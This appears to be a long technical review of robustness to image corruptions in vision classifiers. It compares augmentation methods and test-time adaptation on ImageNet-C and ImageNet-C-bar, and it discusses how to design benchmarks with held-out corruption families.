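ImageNet-C-bar is no harder than ImageNet-C for a standard ResNet-50, but it could still be harder for robust networks in general. To check this, Mintun and colleagues tested five released networks whose robustness doesn't come mainly from data augmentation.

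| Network | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101, pretrained on loosely labelled photographs | 38.1 | 39.2 | +1.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 with Noisy Student training | 52.1 | 52.2 | +0.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55.7 | 53.4 | -2.3 |
| ResNeSt-50d | 44.4 | 41.6 | -2.8 |
| ViT-S, a small vision transformer | 44.5 | 41.1 | -3.4 |

Error fell for three of the networks and rose by at most 1.1 points for the other two. In contrast, it rose for all seven augmentation methods, by 4.5 points on average. ResNeSt-50d and ViT-S each beat the standard ResNet-50 by about 14 points on ImageNet-C and by more than 16 points on ImageNet-C-bar. This is good evidence that the new set does not penalise robust networks in general.

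But these networks also differ from the ResNet-50 in architecture, and some differ in training data. They are probably better classifiers overall, which would help on any set of corruptions. The control therefore doesn't prove that the augmentation methods lost ground because their training images resembled ImageNet-C.

The only two networks in the control that share an architecture, EfficientNet-B0 with and without Noisy Student, fit the main result surprisingly well. Noisy Student retrains a network on pictures that another network has labelled, and Mintun and colleagues describe it as combining new training procedures with data augmentation. It lowered EfficientNet-B0's error by 3.6 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.2 on ImageNet-C-bar, so it kept a third of its gain, like Stylized-ImageNet. This is only one pair, but it makes the control look less reassuring than the changes in error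 suggest, because a method can lose most of its gain without its error rising if the underlying network makes fewer errors on the new set.

### Three corruptions supply most of the remaining gain

The averages combine very different results. The table shows how many points lower each method's error was than the standard network's on each corruption. A negative number means the error was higher.

| Corruption | Standard error (%) | Auto-Augment | Patch Gaussian | Stylized-ImageNet | ANT | AugMix | Deep-Augment | Deep-Augment + AugMix |
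|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue noise sample | 68.6 | 13.8 | 8.3 | 13.9 | 32.8 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 33.7 |
| Single-frequency noise | 79.0 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 9.8 | 15.3 | 11.6 | 28.1 | 31.0 |
| Concentric sine waves | 84.7 | -1.8 | 2.6 | 5.1 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 10.1 | 15.0 |
| Plasma noise | 71.7 | 3.4 | -2.4 | 1.9 | -3.8 | -0.5 | -1.6 | 3.8 |
| Checkerboard | 49.4 | 5.6 | 0.9 | -3.4 | -7.5 | 3.3 | -4.5 | -0.4 |
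| Caustic refraction | 42.8 | -1.0 | 0.7 | -1.3 | -0.5 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Brown noise | 37.5 | 3.0 | -1.4 | -0.3 | -3.5 | -1.3 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Perlin noise | 34.3 | 0.5 | -0.3 | -1.0 | -0.9 | 1.9 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Inverse sparkles | 76.7 | -0.4 | 0.2 | -0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Sparkles | 32.4 | -3.7 | 0.3 | -4.6 | -2.6 | 0.1 | -0.5 | -0.5 |

Every method helped with blue noise sample, the corruption that resembles impulse noise. AugMix lowered error on it by 25 points without training on noise. One reason may be that AugMix blends ordinary pictures with solarised ones. *PRIME* shows that on CIFAR-10 such blends look like impulse noise.

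AutoAugment improved most on the checkerboard corruption, which hides squares of the image. Mintun and colleagues suggest that this is because AutoAugment's geometric operations leave similar empty areas in the training images. Corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar may therefore resemble the images a particular method trains on, even though they are dissimilar to those in ImageNet-C.

To show how much the scores depend on such cases, the researchers recalculated them without the blue noise sample and checkerboard corruptions. On the remaining eight corruptions, the standard network's error was 57.4%, AutoAugment's was 57.3% and Patch Gaussian's was 57.2%, so the two methods had almost no advantage over the standard network. AugMix still had one, with an error of 54.3%, and DeepAugment with AugMix had an error of about 50%, calculated from the individual results.

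Leaving out the three patterned corruptions instead (blue noise sample, single-frequency noise and concentric sine waves) reduces the gains even more. The gain falls from 9.4 points to 2.0 for DeepAugment with AugMix, from 5.3 to 1.1 for AugMix, and from 6.7 to 0.2 for DeepAugment. ANT becomes 2.6 points worse than the standard network, and Stylized-ImageNet 1.3 points worse. This calculation is deliberately unfavourable, since it removes the corruptions on which most of these methods did best. But it shows that the average is a poor guide to how a method will do on a corruption outside these ten.

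High initial error does not explain the large gains on these three corruptions. The standard network also failed on more than 70% of pictures with plasma noise and more than 70% of those with inverse sparkles, but no method lowered either error rate by as much as four percentage points.

The CIFAR-10 results are similarly uneven. Patch Gaussian lowered error on blue noise sample from 42.9% to 9.0% but raised it on transverse chromatic aberration from 42.9% to 59.5%. Its average gain across the nine corruptions other than blue noise sample is about zero, while AugMix's is almost nine points.

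### Do the gains disappear or only shrink?

Mintun and colleagues conclude that transfer to dissimilar corruptions is inconsistent and usually poor, but they are encouraged that AugMix and DeepAugment retain some gains. Both conclusions fit their data because results vary so much between methods.

Patch Gaussian's gain does not seem to generalise. It improves by 1.1 points on ImageNet-C-bar, more than chance variation between training runs would explain, but about three quarters of that comes from the blue noise sample corruption, which arguably shouldn't be in the set. Its average gain on the other nine corruptions is 0.3 points.

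AugMix and DeepAugment with AugMix still outperform the standard network on the dissimilar corruptions. Better recognition of clean photographs can't explain the combination's 9.4-point gain, because *PRIME* reports its clean accuracy as 75.8%, slightly below the standard network's 76.1%. The combination made fewer errors than the standard network on eight of the ten corruptions and was at most half a point worse on the other two.

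But the gain on a typical corruption is much smaller than the average gain. The median gain across the ten corruptions is 3.4 points for the combination, 2.6 for AugMix and 2.0 for DeepAugment. It is about half a point for AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian, and slightly negative for ANT and Stylized-ImageNet. On any one unfamiliar corruption, the best of these methods will probably help a little, and the others may not help at all.

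The methods that train on a wide variety of images generally kept more of their gains than the two that train on noise. Mintun and colleagues argue that more varied training images are more likely to include something close to any new corruption. Stylized-ImageNet doesn't fit this pattern well, since it kept a smaller share of its gains than ANT, which trains on noise.

### Why Stylized-ImageNet lost ground too

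The Stylized-ImageNet result is the hardest to explain by similarity between training images and test corruptions. Its training images did not obviously resemble those in ImageNet-C, yet training on them improved results on the dissimilar corruptions by only a third as much as on ImageNet-C.

Mintun and colleagues suggest an explanation based on frequency. Style transfer mainly changes texture, so training on it may help mostly with corruptions that alter fine detail, and ImageNet-C-bar contains fewer of these than ImageNet-C. The individual results fit this explanation, since the network trained on Stylized-ImageNet did better than the standard network on the three patterned corruptions and worse on six of the other seven. The explanation also matches the trade-off between high and low frequencies that Yin and colleagues found.

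If this explanation is right, it may apply to the other methods too. ImageNet-C-bar differs from ImageNet-C both in its distance from the old corruptions and in its mix of frequencies, and either difference could shrink the gains. For example, ANT trains on noise, so it should do poorly on smooth blotches such as brown noise under either explanation. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because that would require dissimilar corruptions with the same mix of frequencies as ImageNet-C.

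One result suggests that distance is not the whole explanation. Single-frequency noise was distant enough from ImageNet-C to be one of the final ten corruptions, but DeepAugment with AugMix lowered error on it by 31 points, compared with an average of 17 on ImageNet-C. DeepAugment's randomly distorted network might produce similar wave patterns. If so, similarity to the training images would still explain the improvement. Measuring the distance between DeepAugment's images and this corruption would settle the question.

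### Do these corruptions matter in practice?

The selection procedure did not account for how often a corruption occurs in practice. The 30 candidates came from collections of image filters, and the procedure kept those furthest from ImageNet-C. Some are plausible in real pictures, since people apply filters to their photographs and a scene behind moving water may look somewhat like caustic refraction. But few cameras produce concentric sine waves, and a network that fails on them may still work well for most users.

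Choosing dissimilar corruptions also makes ImageNet-C-bar a deliberately difficult test of transfer, not a representative sample of the corruptions a network will be exposed to. A new corruption may well be closer to ImageNet-C than these ten are, and a method would then probably keep more of its gain. The shares in the table are therefore poor estimates of how much robustness carries over in general, but they do show that a good ImageNet-C score does not guarantee good performance on other corruptions.

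This warning matters most where a rare corruption can cause serious harm. Mintun and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that does well on the usual benchmarks but fails under an important corruption unlike those in the benchmarks, such as glare. They did not test glare or any other real degradation.

*3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022) uses the geometry of a scene to simulate more realistic corruptions, such as camera motion, depth of field and changes in lighting, which flat image filters can only approximate. Methods designed for robustness, including ones with varied augmentation, performed far worse on these corruptions. This drop is weaker evidence of overfitting than the results on ImageNet-C-bar, because the new corruptions may just be harder. But it suggests that the problem isn't limited to artificial patterns such as checkerboards and sine waves.

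## What improves robustness to corruptions absent from training?

Training on a broad mixture of altered images is the best-supported way to improve robustness to corruptions absent from training. It works because only a small share of the images needs to resemble a corruption for the network to handle it. Several newer methods widen this mixture, and some do considerably better than AugMix on the ten corruptions of ImageNet-C-bar. Another approach keeps the training unchanged and adapts the network to the corrupted images at test time.

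### The case for breadth

A broad mixture of augmentations can work almost as well as one chosen to resemble the test corruptions, even though most of its images have nothing to do with any particular corruption. Mintun and colleagues sorted AugMix transforms by distance to the test corruptions. Training only on the closest gained just one percentage point over the ordinary mixture, while training only on the farthest lost about five.

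These figures give a rough idea of when specialising is worthwhile. Suppose a network trained only for one set of corruptions gains one point on that set and loses five on a dissimilar set. It does better overall only if more than five sixths of the corrupted pictures it has to classify come from the first set. This assumes that images suited to the first set help as little with the second as the farthest transforms did in the experiment, which covered only CIFAR-10.

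Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, give a mathematical version of the argument. Let $\alpha$ be the unknown distribution of corruptions that a classifier will face and $\beta$ the distribution it trains on. They assume that for every set $W$ of corruptions

$$\alpha(W)>0\ \Rightarrow\ \beta(W)>0,$$

and that no corruption drawn from $\beta$ changes the correct label. If the network is also capable of representing the correct classifier, training on $\beta$ reaches the lowest possible error under $\alpha$ as the amount of data grows without limit. The training distribution has to cover the test corruptions, but it doesn't have to match how often they occur. The result doesn't show how rare a corruption can be in a finite training set, and it assumes the coverage that is in doubt when a corruption is new.

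An experiment in *PRIME* shows that the irrelevant images do little harm to accuracy. The table gives percent accuracy on ImageNet-100-C for ResNet-18 networks trained with random changes to an image's frequencies, geometry or colours, or with all three.

| Training changes | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | All corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 48.6 | 54.8 | 62.6 | 49.7 |
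| Frequencies | 60.7 | 55.4 | 66.6 | 72.9 | 64.1 |
| Geometry | 30.1 | 56.2 | 57.6 | 65.4 | 53.8 |
| Colours | 67.4 | 52.6 | 54.4 | 67.1 | 59.9 |
| All three | 78.8 | 58.3 | 66.0 | 74.8 | 68.8 |

Each kind of change makes up a smaller share of the training in the combined version. The network trained this way still did better on noise, blur and digital corruptions than the best network trained on a single kind, and was only 0.6 points worse on weather.

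However, a large number of transforms can still cover a narrow range of corruptions. AugMix can produce millions of transforms, but they all come from the same nine basic operations, and in Mintun and colleagues' tests it did not lower error on brown noise or plasma noise. Later methods changed the basic operations to cover more corruptions.

### Two ways to widen the mixture

PRIME replaces AugMix's fixed operations with three families of random ones. The first passes the image through a small filter with random values, the second moves pixels along a smooth random displacement, and the third remaps colours along a random sum of sine curves. PRIME draws the operations in each family from the maximum-entropy distribution, which is the most random one for a given strength and smoothness. It makes three versions of the image, applying up to three operations in a row to each, and blends them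 with the original.

The researchers set the maximum strengths by eye, making the changes as strong as they could while keeping the object recognisable. When they broadened the range by scaling all the strengths up from a low level, accuracy on corrupted images rose but clean accuracy fell. Beyond a certain point, both declined slightly.

In *PixMix*, Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021) mix pictures from outside the training set into training photographs. They collected 14,230 fractals from an art website and 4,700 feature visualisations, which are synthetic images that strongly activate particular units in a network. PixMix starts with a photograph or an altered copy of it, then adds or multiplies in either another altered copy or one of the outside pictures, repeating this step up to four times. The result keeps the photograph's label. They chose fractals for their organised contours and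 patterns, reasoning that random noise adds disorder but little structure.

Most of the improvement came from blending each photograph with altered copies of itself, which lowered error on CIFAR-100-C from 50.0% to 34.1%. Blending in fractals and feature visualisations as well lowered it to 30.5%. Using 300,000 ordinary photographs from the internet instead of the fractals and feature visualisations gave 34.5%, so the extra gain depended on which pictures were added.

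### Scores on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar

The table shows each method's average error, in percent, with a ResNet-50 on the two benchmarks, and its gain over the standard network in the same set of tests.

| Results from | Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Standard | 62.0 | 61.0 | – | – |
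| | Cutout | 60.9 | 60.2 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| | AutoAugment | 58.3 | 58.0 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| | Mixup | 57.4 | 55.0 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| | AugMix | 56.1 | 56.5 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| | Stylized-ImageNet | 55.9 | 57.6 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| | PixMix | 51.5 | 44.3 | 10.4 | 16.7 |
| *PRIME* | Standard | 60.8 | 60.0 | – | – |
| | AugMix | 51.7 | 53.5 | 9.1 | 6.5 |
| | DeepAugment | 47.4 | 51.7 | 13.4 | 8.3 |
| | PRIME | 45.0 | 50.4 | 15.8 | 9.6 |

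The ImageNet-C errors in the upper group come from multiplying each published corruption error by AlexNet's error rate, because Hendrycks and colleagues report only mCE for that benchmark. *PRIME* also lists the standard network's ImageNet-C error as 61.9%, but its results for the individual corruptions average about 60.9%.

The two groups are not directly comparable. AugMix's error on ImageNet-C differs by more than four points between them, partly because Hendrycks and colleagues trained it without the penalty for inconsistent predictions. They also fine-tuned a pretrained network for 90 epochs (passes through the training data). Their standard network may not have had this extra training, since its clean error is identical to the ordinary ResNet-50's. But extra training can't explain PixMix's result, because Cutout gained only about one point on either benchmark.

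PRIME was the most accurate method in its group on both benchmarks, but its lead shrank on the dissimilar corruptions. It beat DeepAugment by 2.4 points on ImageNet-C and by 1.3 on ImageNet-C-bar. A more closely matched comparison on ImageNet-100, with a ResNet-18 and 100 epochs of training for each method, gave a similar result:

| Training method | Accuracy on ImageNet-100-C | Accuracy on ImageNet-100-C-bar |
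|---|---|---|
| Standard | 49.7% | 55.1% |
| AugMix | 60.7% | 61.0% |
| DeepAugment | 67.7% | 63.8% |
| PRIME | 71.6% | 65.0% |

On the dissimilar corruptions, PRIME kept 45% of its gain and AugMix kept 54%, but PRIME was still four points more accurate. The share of the gain that a method keeps shows how much the first benchmark overstates its improvement, but doesn't show which method is best. PRIME was seven points less accurate than the standard network on checkerboard and three points less accurate on sparkles.

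### Why PixMix gained more on the dissimilar set

PixMix gained more on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, the opposite of what overfitting to ImageNet-C would produce. It lowered error on all ten ImageNet-C-bar corruptions, by 38 points on concentric sine waves, 33 on single-frequency noise and 29 on plasma noise, but by only 4 each on Perlin noise and caustic refraction.

The largest gains may come from an accidental resemblance between PixMix's training images and the new corruptions. The feature visualisations come from the early layers of networks, whose units typically respond to stripes and repeating textures, and many fractals contain cloud-like swirls. Mixup, which blends pairs of photographs, also gained more on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C. Several of the new corruptions lay a pattern over the picture, so training on blended pictures may help particularly with these. Measuring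 the distance between PixMix's training images and the new corruptions would test this explanation.

Without the three corruptions on which it gained most, PixMix's average gain on the other seven is 9.4 points, close to its gain on ImageNet-C. AugMix's average gain on those seven is 4.6 points. The small-image benchmarks provide another check, because CIFAR-10-C-bar contains none of the three excluded corruptions. PixMix kept 76% of its gain on CIFAR-10 and 78% on CIFAR-100, only slightly more than AugMix's 71% and 74%. PixMix therefore seems more robust to unfamiliar corruptions than AugMix, but its 16.7-point gain on ImageNet-C-bar probably overstates how much it would help with others.

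### Choosing the worst corruption

Random augmentation prepares a network for the average corruption in the mixture. Calian and colleagues instead search for the alterations that the classifier currently handles worst. Their method, AdversarialAugment, passes a training image through an image-to-image network, such as one built for compression, and changes that network's weights until the classifier's loss is as high as possible. The classifier then trains on the result:

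$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\nu}L\big(f_\theta(c_{\phi+\delta}(x)),y\big)\Big].$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the classifier, $c_\phi$ the image-to-image network, $\delta$ the change to its weights and $L$ the loss. The limit $\nu$ keeps the object recognisable.

Calian and colleagues also checked whether their image-to-image networks could reproduce the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. Two of the networks approximated most of the corruptions well, but not brightness or snow. This supports the coverage assumption for CIFAR-10-C but doesn't test it for new corruptions.

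The method works best when combined with others. Used alone on CIFAR-10-C, it lowered average error from 29.4% to 15.5%, compared with 12.3% for AugMix. Adding it to the combination of AugMix and DeepAugment lowered error only from 8.0% to 7.8%. On ImageNet, with images reduced to 128 × 128 pixels, adding it to the same combination lowered mCE from 70.1 to 62.9. Most of the improvement came from digital corruptions, where error fell from 59.1% to 44.3%. Error on noise and blur fell by less than three points each, and error on weather did not improve.

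The gain could be uneven because the image-to-image networks produce artefacts similar to pixelation and JPEG compression. A score on ImageNet-C-bar would help settle this, but Calian and colleagues' main results don't include one.

Ordinary adversarial training, which searches for small pixel changes instead, has had mixed results. In Calian and colleagues' tests, one version lowered average error on CIFAR-10-C to 17.4%. Error on noise fell from 43.0% to 13.9%, but error on weather barely changed. Two versions that Hendrycks and colleagues tested on ImageNet did worse than the standard network on both benchmarks. Their errors on ImageNet-C-bar were 64.9% and 68.0%, against 61.0% for the standard network. They also misclassified 37.2% and 45.5% of clean photographs, so the training may have been too strong, and these results don't rule out a benefit from a weaker version.

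### Adapting to the corruption at test time

All these methods depend on training images that happen to cover the corruption. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* avoids that guess by using the corrupted test images themselves, without their labels. A corruption shifts the values inside a network, so the mean and variance stored in its batch normalisation layers no longer fit. The method re-estimates them from $n$ corrupted images and leaves the network's weights unchanged:

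$$\bar\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t,\qquad \bar\sigma^2=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\sigma_s^2+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\sigma_t^2 .$$

The subscript $s$ marks the stored statistics and $t$ those of the test images. The number $N$ sets the weight of the stored statistics. With $N=16$ and eight test images, for example, that weight is two thirds.

The table shows mCE on ImageNet-C for ResNet-50 networks. The last column uses all 50,000 images for the standard network and 4,096 at a time for the others.

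| Training method | No adaptation | Eight images | Full adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 55.4 | 51.0 |
| ANT | 63.4 | 56.1 | 53.6 |
| DeepAugment | 60.4 | 52.3 | 49.4 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 53.6 | 48.4 | 45.4 |

Adapting the standard network to eight unlabelled images improved it about as much as AugMix training did, and combining the two gave most of the sum of their separate gains. Adapting to a single image lowered the standard network's mCE to 71.4. Without the stored statistics ($N=0$), however, the network needed about eight images to match its unadapted score.

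Training still affects accuracy when a model is adapted. On ImageNet-100-C, a standard ResNet-18 reached 63.9% accuracy after full adaptation, while one trained with PRIME reached 71.6% without adaptation and 75.3% after adaptation with eight images.

The main condition is that all images used for adaptation share one corruption at one severity. In a mixed batch, the new statistics would average over several corruptions and might fit none of them well. The condition is realistic for a camera with a dirty lens or a car driving through fog for an hour, but less so for a website that receives photographs from thousands of different phones, where only adaptation to single images would apply directly.

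The method also requires batch normalisation, which many vision transformers don't have. A ResNet-50 built with a different kind of normalisation had an mCE of 72.4, which was better than the standard network without adaptation but ten points worse than the standard network with adaptation. For the largest network pretrained on billions of web images, adaptation raised mCE slightly.

The change in the statistics can also help estimate a network's error on a new corruption, again without labels, because error tends to be higher when the shift is larger. But when the researchers fitted this relationship on one corruption and applied it to others in the same group, such as one type of blur and then the other blurs, the estimates were typically off by 5 to 15 percentage points.

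These tests predate ImageNet-C-bar, so they don't show how much adaptation helps with its ten corruptions. Adaptation doesn't rely on resemblance to training images, so it should be less likely than augmentation to fail on these corruptions. How much it helps should depend on how far each corruption shifts the network's statistics.

### A gain that shrinks without any augmentation

Recent work also tries to improve robustness without altering the training images. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, found that a network's first layers respond most similarly to clean and corrupted images early in training. One of their two methods freezes these layers early in training, and the other returns them to an earlier state partway through and then updates them slowly.

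For a WideResNet-50 on ImageNet-100, the second method lowered mCE from 88.3 to 71.8 on the original corruptions but only from 88.4 to 82.3 on the dissimilar ones. On some other architectures, the gains on the two sets were similar. Yang and colleagues also combined each method with five existing techniques, including AugMix and AutoAugment, on the full ImageNet. All ten combinations lowered mCE on ImageNet-C, by 2.7 points on average, but six raised it on ImageNet-C-bar, where the average rose slightly. The gains that Yang and colleagues describe as consistent are so only when averaged over four benchmarks.

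Lower clean accuracy, which fell by about two points in nine of the ten combinations, probably explains part of the smaller gain on ImageNet-C-bar. But the methods add no altered images to training, so resemblance between new training images and ImageNet-C can't explain why they help more on ImageNet-C. The frequency explanation fits better, because Yang and colleagues found that their methods mainly reduce errors caused by middle and high frequencies, and ImageNet-C-bar has fewer corruptions of fine detail. A smaller gain on ImageNet-C-bar therefore doesn't prove that a method trained on images resembling ImageNet-C's corruptions.

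### Has ImageNet-C-bar become a target for tuning?

The work on PRIME, PixMix and the early-layer methods shows no clear sign of overfitting to ImageNet-C-bar, but researchers now see their scores on it while comparing versions of a method. Yang and colleagues, for example, plot accuracy on its ImageNet-100 version against the timing of their intervention and the learning rate. They say they reserved all corrupted datasets for testing. The results also vary little over most of the range, so using them to choose the best setting would have improved the scores little.

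Hendrycks and colleagues compared three sets of outside pictures on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar. The combination they adopted had the lowest error on ImageNet-C-bar (44.3%, against 45.3% and 47.4%), but one of the alternatives had a better mCE on ImageNet-C. The low ImageNet-C-bar error may not be why they chose the combination, since they also judged it on other tests, including calibration and the detection of unfamiliar objects. The mixing settings they chose for CIFAR-100 also had the lowest error on CIFAR-100-C of the nine they report, but the errors ranged only from 30.5% to 31.6%.

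Differences this small can't account for PixMix's lead over AugMix. They could determine which method scores higher when two are only a point apart, as PRIME and DeepAugment are on ImageNet-C-bar. If researchers use these scores to choose between versions, the ten corruptions serve as validation data and are no longer held out.

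## How should a test on held-out corruptions be designed?

A sound test excludes whole families of corruptions from training and tuning, sets them at a known difficulty, and reports the result for each one. It splits the data by type of corruption, not by photograph, so Mintun and colleagues would apply the validation and test corruptions to the same ImageNet photographs.

### An objection from the reuse of ImageNet

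Years of experience with ordinary test photographs suggest that this precaution may be unnecessary. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the original collection procedures to obtain 10,000 new ImageNet photographs and 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images. They then tested models from a decade of research on them. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 11 to 14 points, but the ranking of the models hardly changed, and the new accuracy closely followed the old:

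$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}=1.11\cdot\mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}}-20.2\% .$$

A model that was ten points better on the old photographs was about eleven points better on the new ones. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69, so a ten-point lead grew to about 17 points. If researchers had gradually fitted their models to the old test photographs, gains on those photographs should have shrunk on the new ones, but they grew. Recht and colleagues think the new photographs were slightly harder. Their experiment can't exclude overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy on new photographs by the same amount, but this wouldn't change the ranking.

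The reply is that ImageNet-C has thousands of photographs but only fifteen corruption types. A standard bound in statistics shows how much this matters. If researchers fix $k$ methods in advance and test them on $n$ independent items, then with probability $1-\delta$ every measured accuracy lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value. For a thousand methods and 95% confidence, the margin is one percentage point with 50,000 photographs and 59 points with fifteen corruptions. The bound covers the worst case, and real errors are much smaller than 59 points, but fifteen types offer no useful guarantee.

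One reason that Recht and colleagues suggest for the lack of overfitting also does not apply to corruption benchmarks. Reusing a test set does harm only if researchers can choose among models whose test scores deviate from their true accuracy by different amounts, and standard training may produce networks too similar for that. Augmentation methods such as Patch Gaussian and AugMix, however, help with different corruptions.

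Rankings of ordinary classifiers also become less stable when the kind of picture changes. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve networks that had learned their features without labels. The top three on ImageNet kept their order on the new photographs from Recht and colleagues. On drawings and other renditions, the top two fell to seventh and eighth place, and the third rose to first.

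### How one family can decide a ranking

Suppose method A lowers error by 20 points on each of ImageNet-C's three noise corruptions and leaves error on the others unchanged, while method B lowers it by 3.5 points on every corruption.

| Corruptions | Gain of A (points) | Gain of B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise (3 types) | 20 | 3.5 |
| Blur (4 types) | 0 | 3.5 |
| Weather (4 types) | 0 | 3.5 |
| Digital (4 types) | 0 | 3.5 |
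| Mean of the 15 types | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Mean of the 4 groups | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Mean without noise | 0 | 3.5 |

A has the better official average, although B is better on twelve of the fifteen corruptions. Weighting the groups equally increases A's lead, because noise then counts for a quarter of the score instead of a fifth. A's lead depends entirely on the noise group, which becomes clear only when that group is left out.

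The grouping also affects how certain A's gain appears. The fifteen types are not independent, since A's results on the three noises are in effect one result measured three times. With the four groups as the independent units, A's mean gain is 5.0 points with a standard error of 5.0, which is little evidence that A helps with corruptions in general. Treating the fifteen types as independent would give a mean gain of 4.0 points with a standard error of 2.1, which would look like fair evidence.

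Real corruptions within a group are not perfect copies of one another, so the truth lies somewhere between fifteen and four. Correlations between the scores of different models give a rough estimate. If $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between corruptions $i$ and $j$, with $\rho_{ii}=1$, and scores vary equally on all of them, an average over $n$ corruptions varies between models as much as an average over

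$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n^2}{\sum_{i,j}\rho_{ij}}$$

independent ones. With the average correlations that Laugros and colleagues found, 0.67 within groups and 0.10 between them, ImageNet-C's four groups give $n_{\text{eff}}\approx3.8$. The calculation is only illustrative, since the two groupings differ, but it suggests that the benchmark contains far fewer than fifteen independent tests.

### Hold out whole families

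A test on a held-out corruption that closely resembles corruptions in the training data measures little more than robustness to those training corruptions. This affects how to interpret the results of *BIRD*, which describes a way to pass robustness from one network (the teacher) to another (the student). The teacher trains on a simpler dataset under the fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions. The student trains only on clean photographs from a harder dataset and learns to reproduce the pattern of similarities that the teacher computes among them. The test uses ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions, including speckle noise.

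With a CIFAR-10 teacher and a CIFAR-100 student, both ResNet-18s, accuracy on clean and corrupted images combined rose from 52.0% to 57.4%. The best rival method reached 55.4%. The student's accuracy on clean images fell by two points, so the combined figures, if anything, understate the gain in robustness.

The student had never trained on a corrupted image, so the test is good evidence that robustness can pass between networks with different training data. It is much weaker evidence that the student can handle unfamiliar corruptions because, as Mintun and colleagues point out, the four test corruptions closely resemble the fifteen its teacher trained on. A test of unfamiliar noise would remove all pixel noise from the teacher's training and then test the student on every type of pixel noise.

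Designers need to define corruption families by measured transfer or feature distance, because names are a poor guide to what belongs in a family. Frosted glass blur, for example, often behaves like noise, so a noise test that leaves it in the training data would be too easy. Designers also need to check the actual training images against the held-out family, because augmentations can resemble the corruptions in it. *PRIME*'s colour blends, for instance, look noisy. Mintun and colleagues recommend treating an augmentation that resembles a test corruption with the same care as an identical one.

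### Match the difficulty

Lower accuracy on a new test set doesn't by itself show overfitting, because the new set may simply be harder. Recht and colleagues assembled three versions of their ImageNet test set from one pool of correctly labelled photographs. The versions differed in how often human annotators had matched the photographs to their categories. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original set for one version and 2.1 points higher for another. If this difference in selection can shift accuracy by about 14 points, corruptions with freely chosen strengths can shift it much further.

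One solution is to set the strengths so that a standard network makes about as many errors on the new corruptions as on the old ones, as Mintun and colleagues did for ImageNet-C-bar. Another is to express each gain as a share of what direct training on the corruption would achieve, as the overlapping score does. *BIRD* uses a simpler version, the performance gap recovered:

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\min\left(\max\left(0,\ \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{after}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{before}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{ceiling}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{before}}}\right),\ 1\right).$$

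The ceiling is the accuracy of a student trained on the test corruptions. When the teacher used CIFAR-10 and the student used CIFAR-100, the method recovered 32.6% of the gap, averaged over three network designs, and the next-best method recovered 16.2%. The share recovered is easier to compare across corruptions than raw accuracy points, but setting negative values to zero hides harm. A method that recovers 20% of the gap on one corruption and loses the same share on another would average 10% instead of 0. A held-out test should keep the negative values, since it is partly meant to detect lower accuracy on unfamiliar corruptions.

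### Fix every choice before the test

A corruption is no longer held out once researchers look at its scores while choosing a method's settings. Mintun and colleagues fixed their ten corruptions in advance, and the people who develop a method likewise have to fix its settings before they look at its scores on the held-out corruptions.

*BIRD* does not make clear whether its four extra corruptions were kept out of tuning. For each method with additional settings, it reports the best result from a range of values and mentions no separate corruptions for choosing among them. If the values were chosen by their scores on the four extra corruptions, those corruptions also served as validation data. Rival methods benefited from the same practice, so the comparison may still be fair even if all the scores are slightly too high. *BIRD* also used images with ImageNet-C corruptions to choose which layer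 of the teacher to copy, and does not specify whether these included the four extra corruptions. This probably matters little, because nearby layers gave similar results.

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) separates tuning attacks from test attacks in its benchmark, ImageNet-UA. Most of the nineteen attacks are corruptions whose details a search algorithm adjusts until the classifier fails. Defenders may use eleven of the attacks for tuning but may not train on the other eight, which make up the test. A corruption benchmark could use the same division, provided that the tuning set is broad and its corruptions are not closely related to those in the test.

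### Report each corruption

Results from ImageNet-UA show how a single item in a test can determine the average. Kaufmann and colleagues compared two kinds of adversarial training, one that limits the overall size of the change to a picture ($L_2$) and one that limits the change to any single pixel value ($L_\infty$). The table gives the percentage of pictures that each ResNet-50 classified correctly under attack.

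| Attack | Standard | $L_2$ training | $L_\infty$ training |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG (changes to the compressed data) | 0.0 | 39.7 | 6.9 |
| Elastic (warping) | 4.4 | 11.9 | 11.8 |
| Wood (overlaid rings) | 6.3 | 19.4 | 23.9 |
| Glitch (shifted colour bands) | 0.4 | 12.2 | 14.4 |
| Kaleidoscope (coloured polygons) | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
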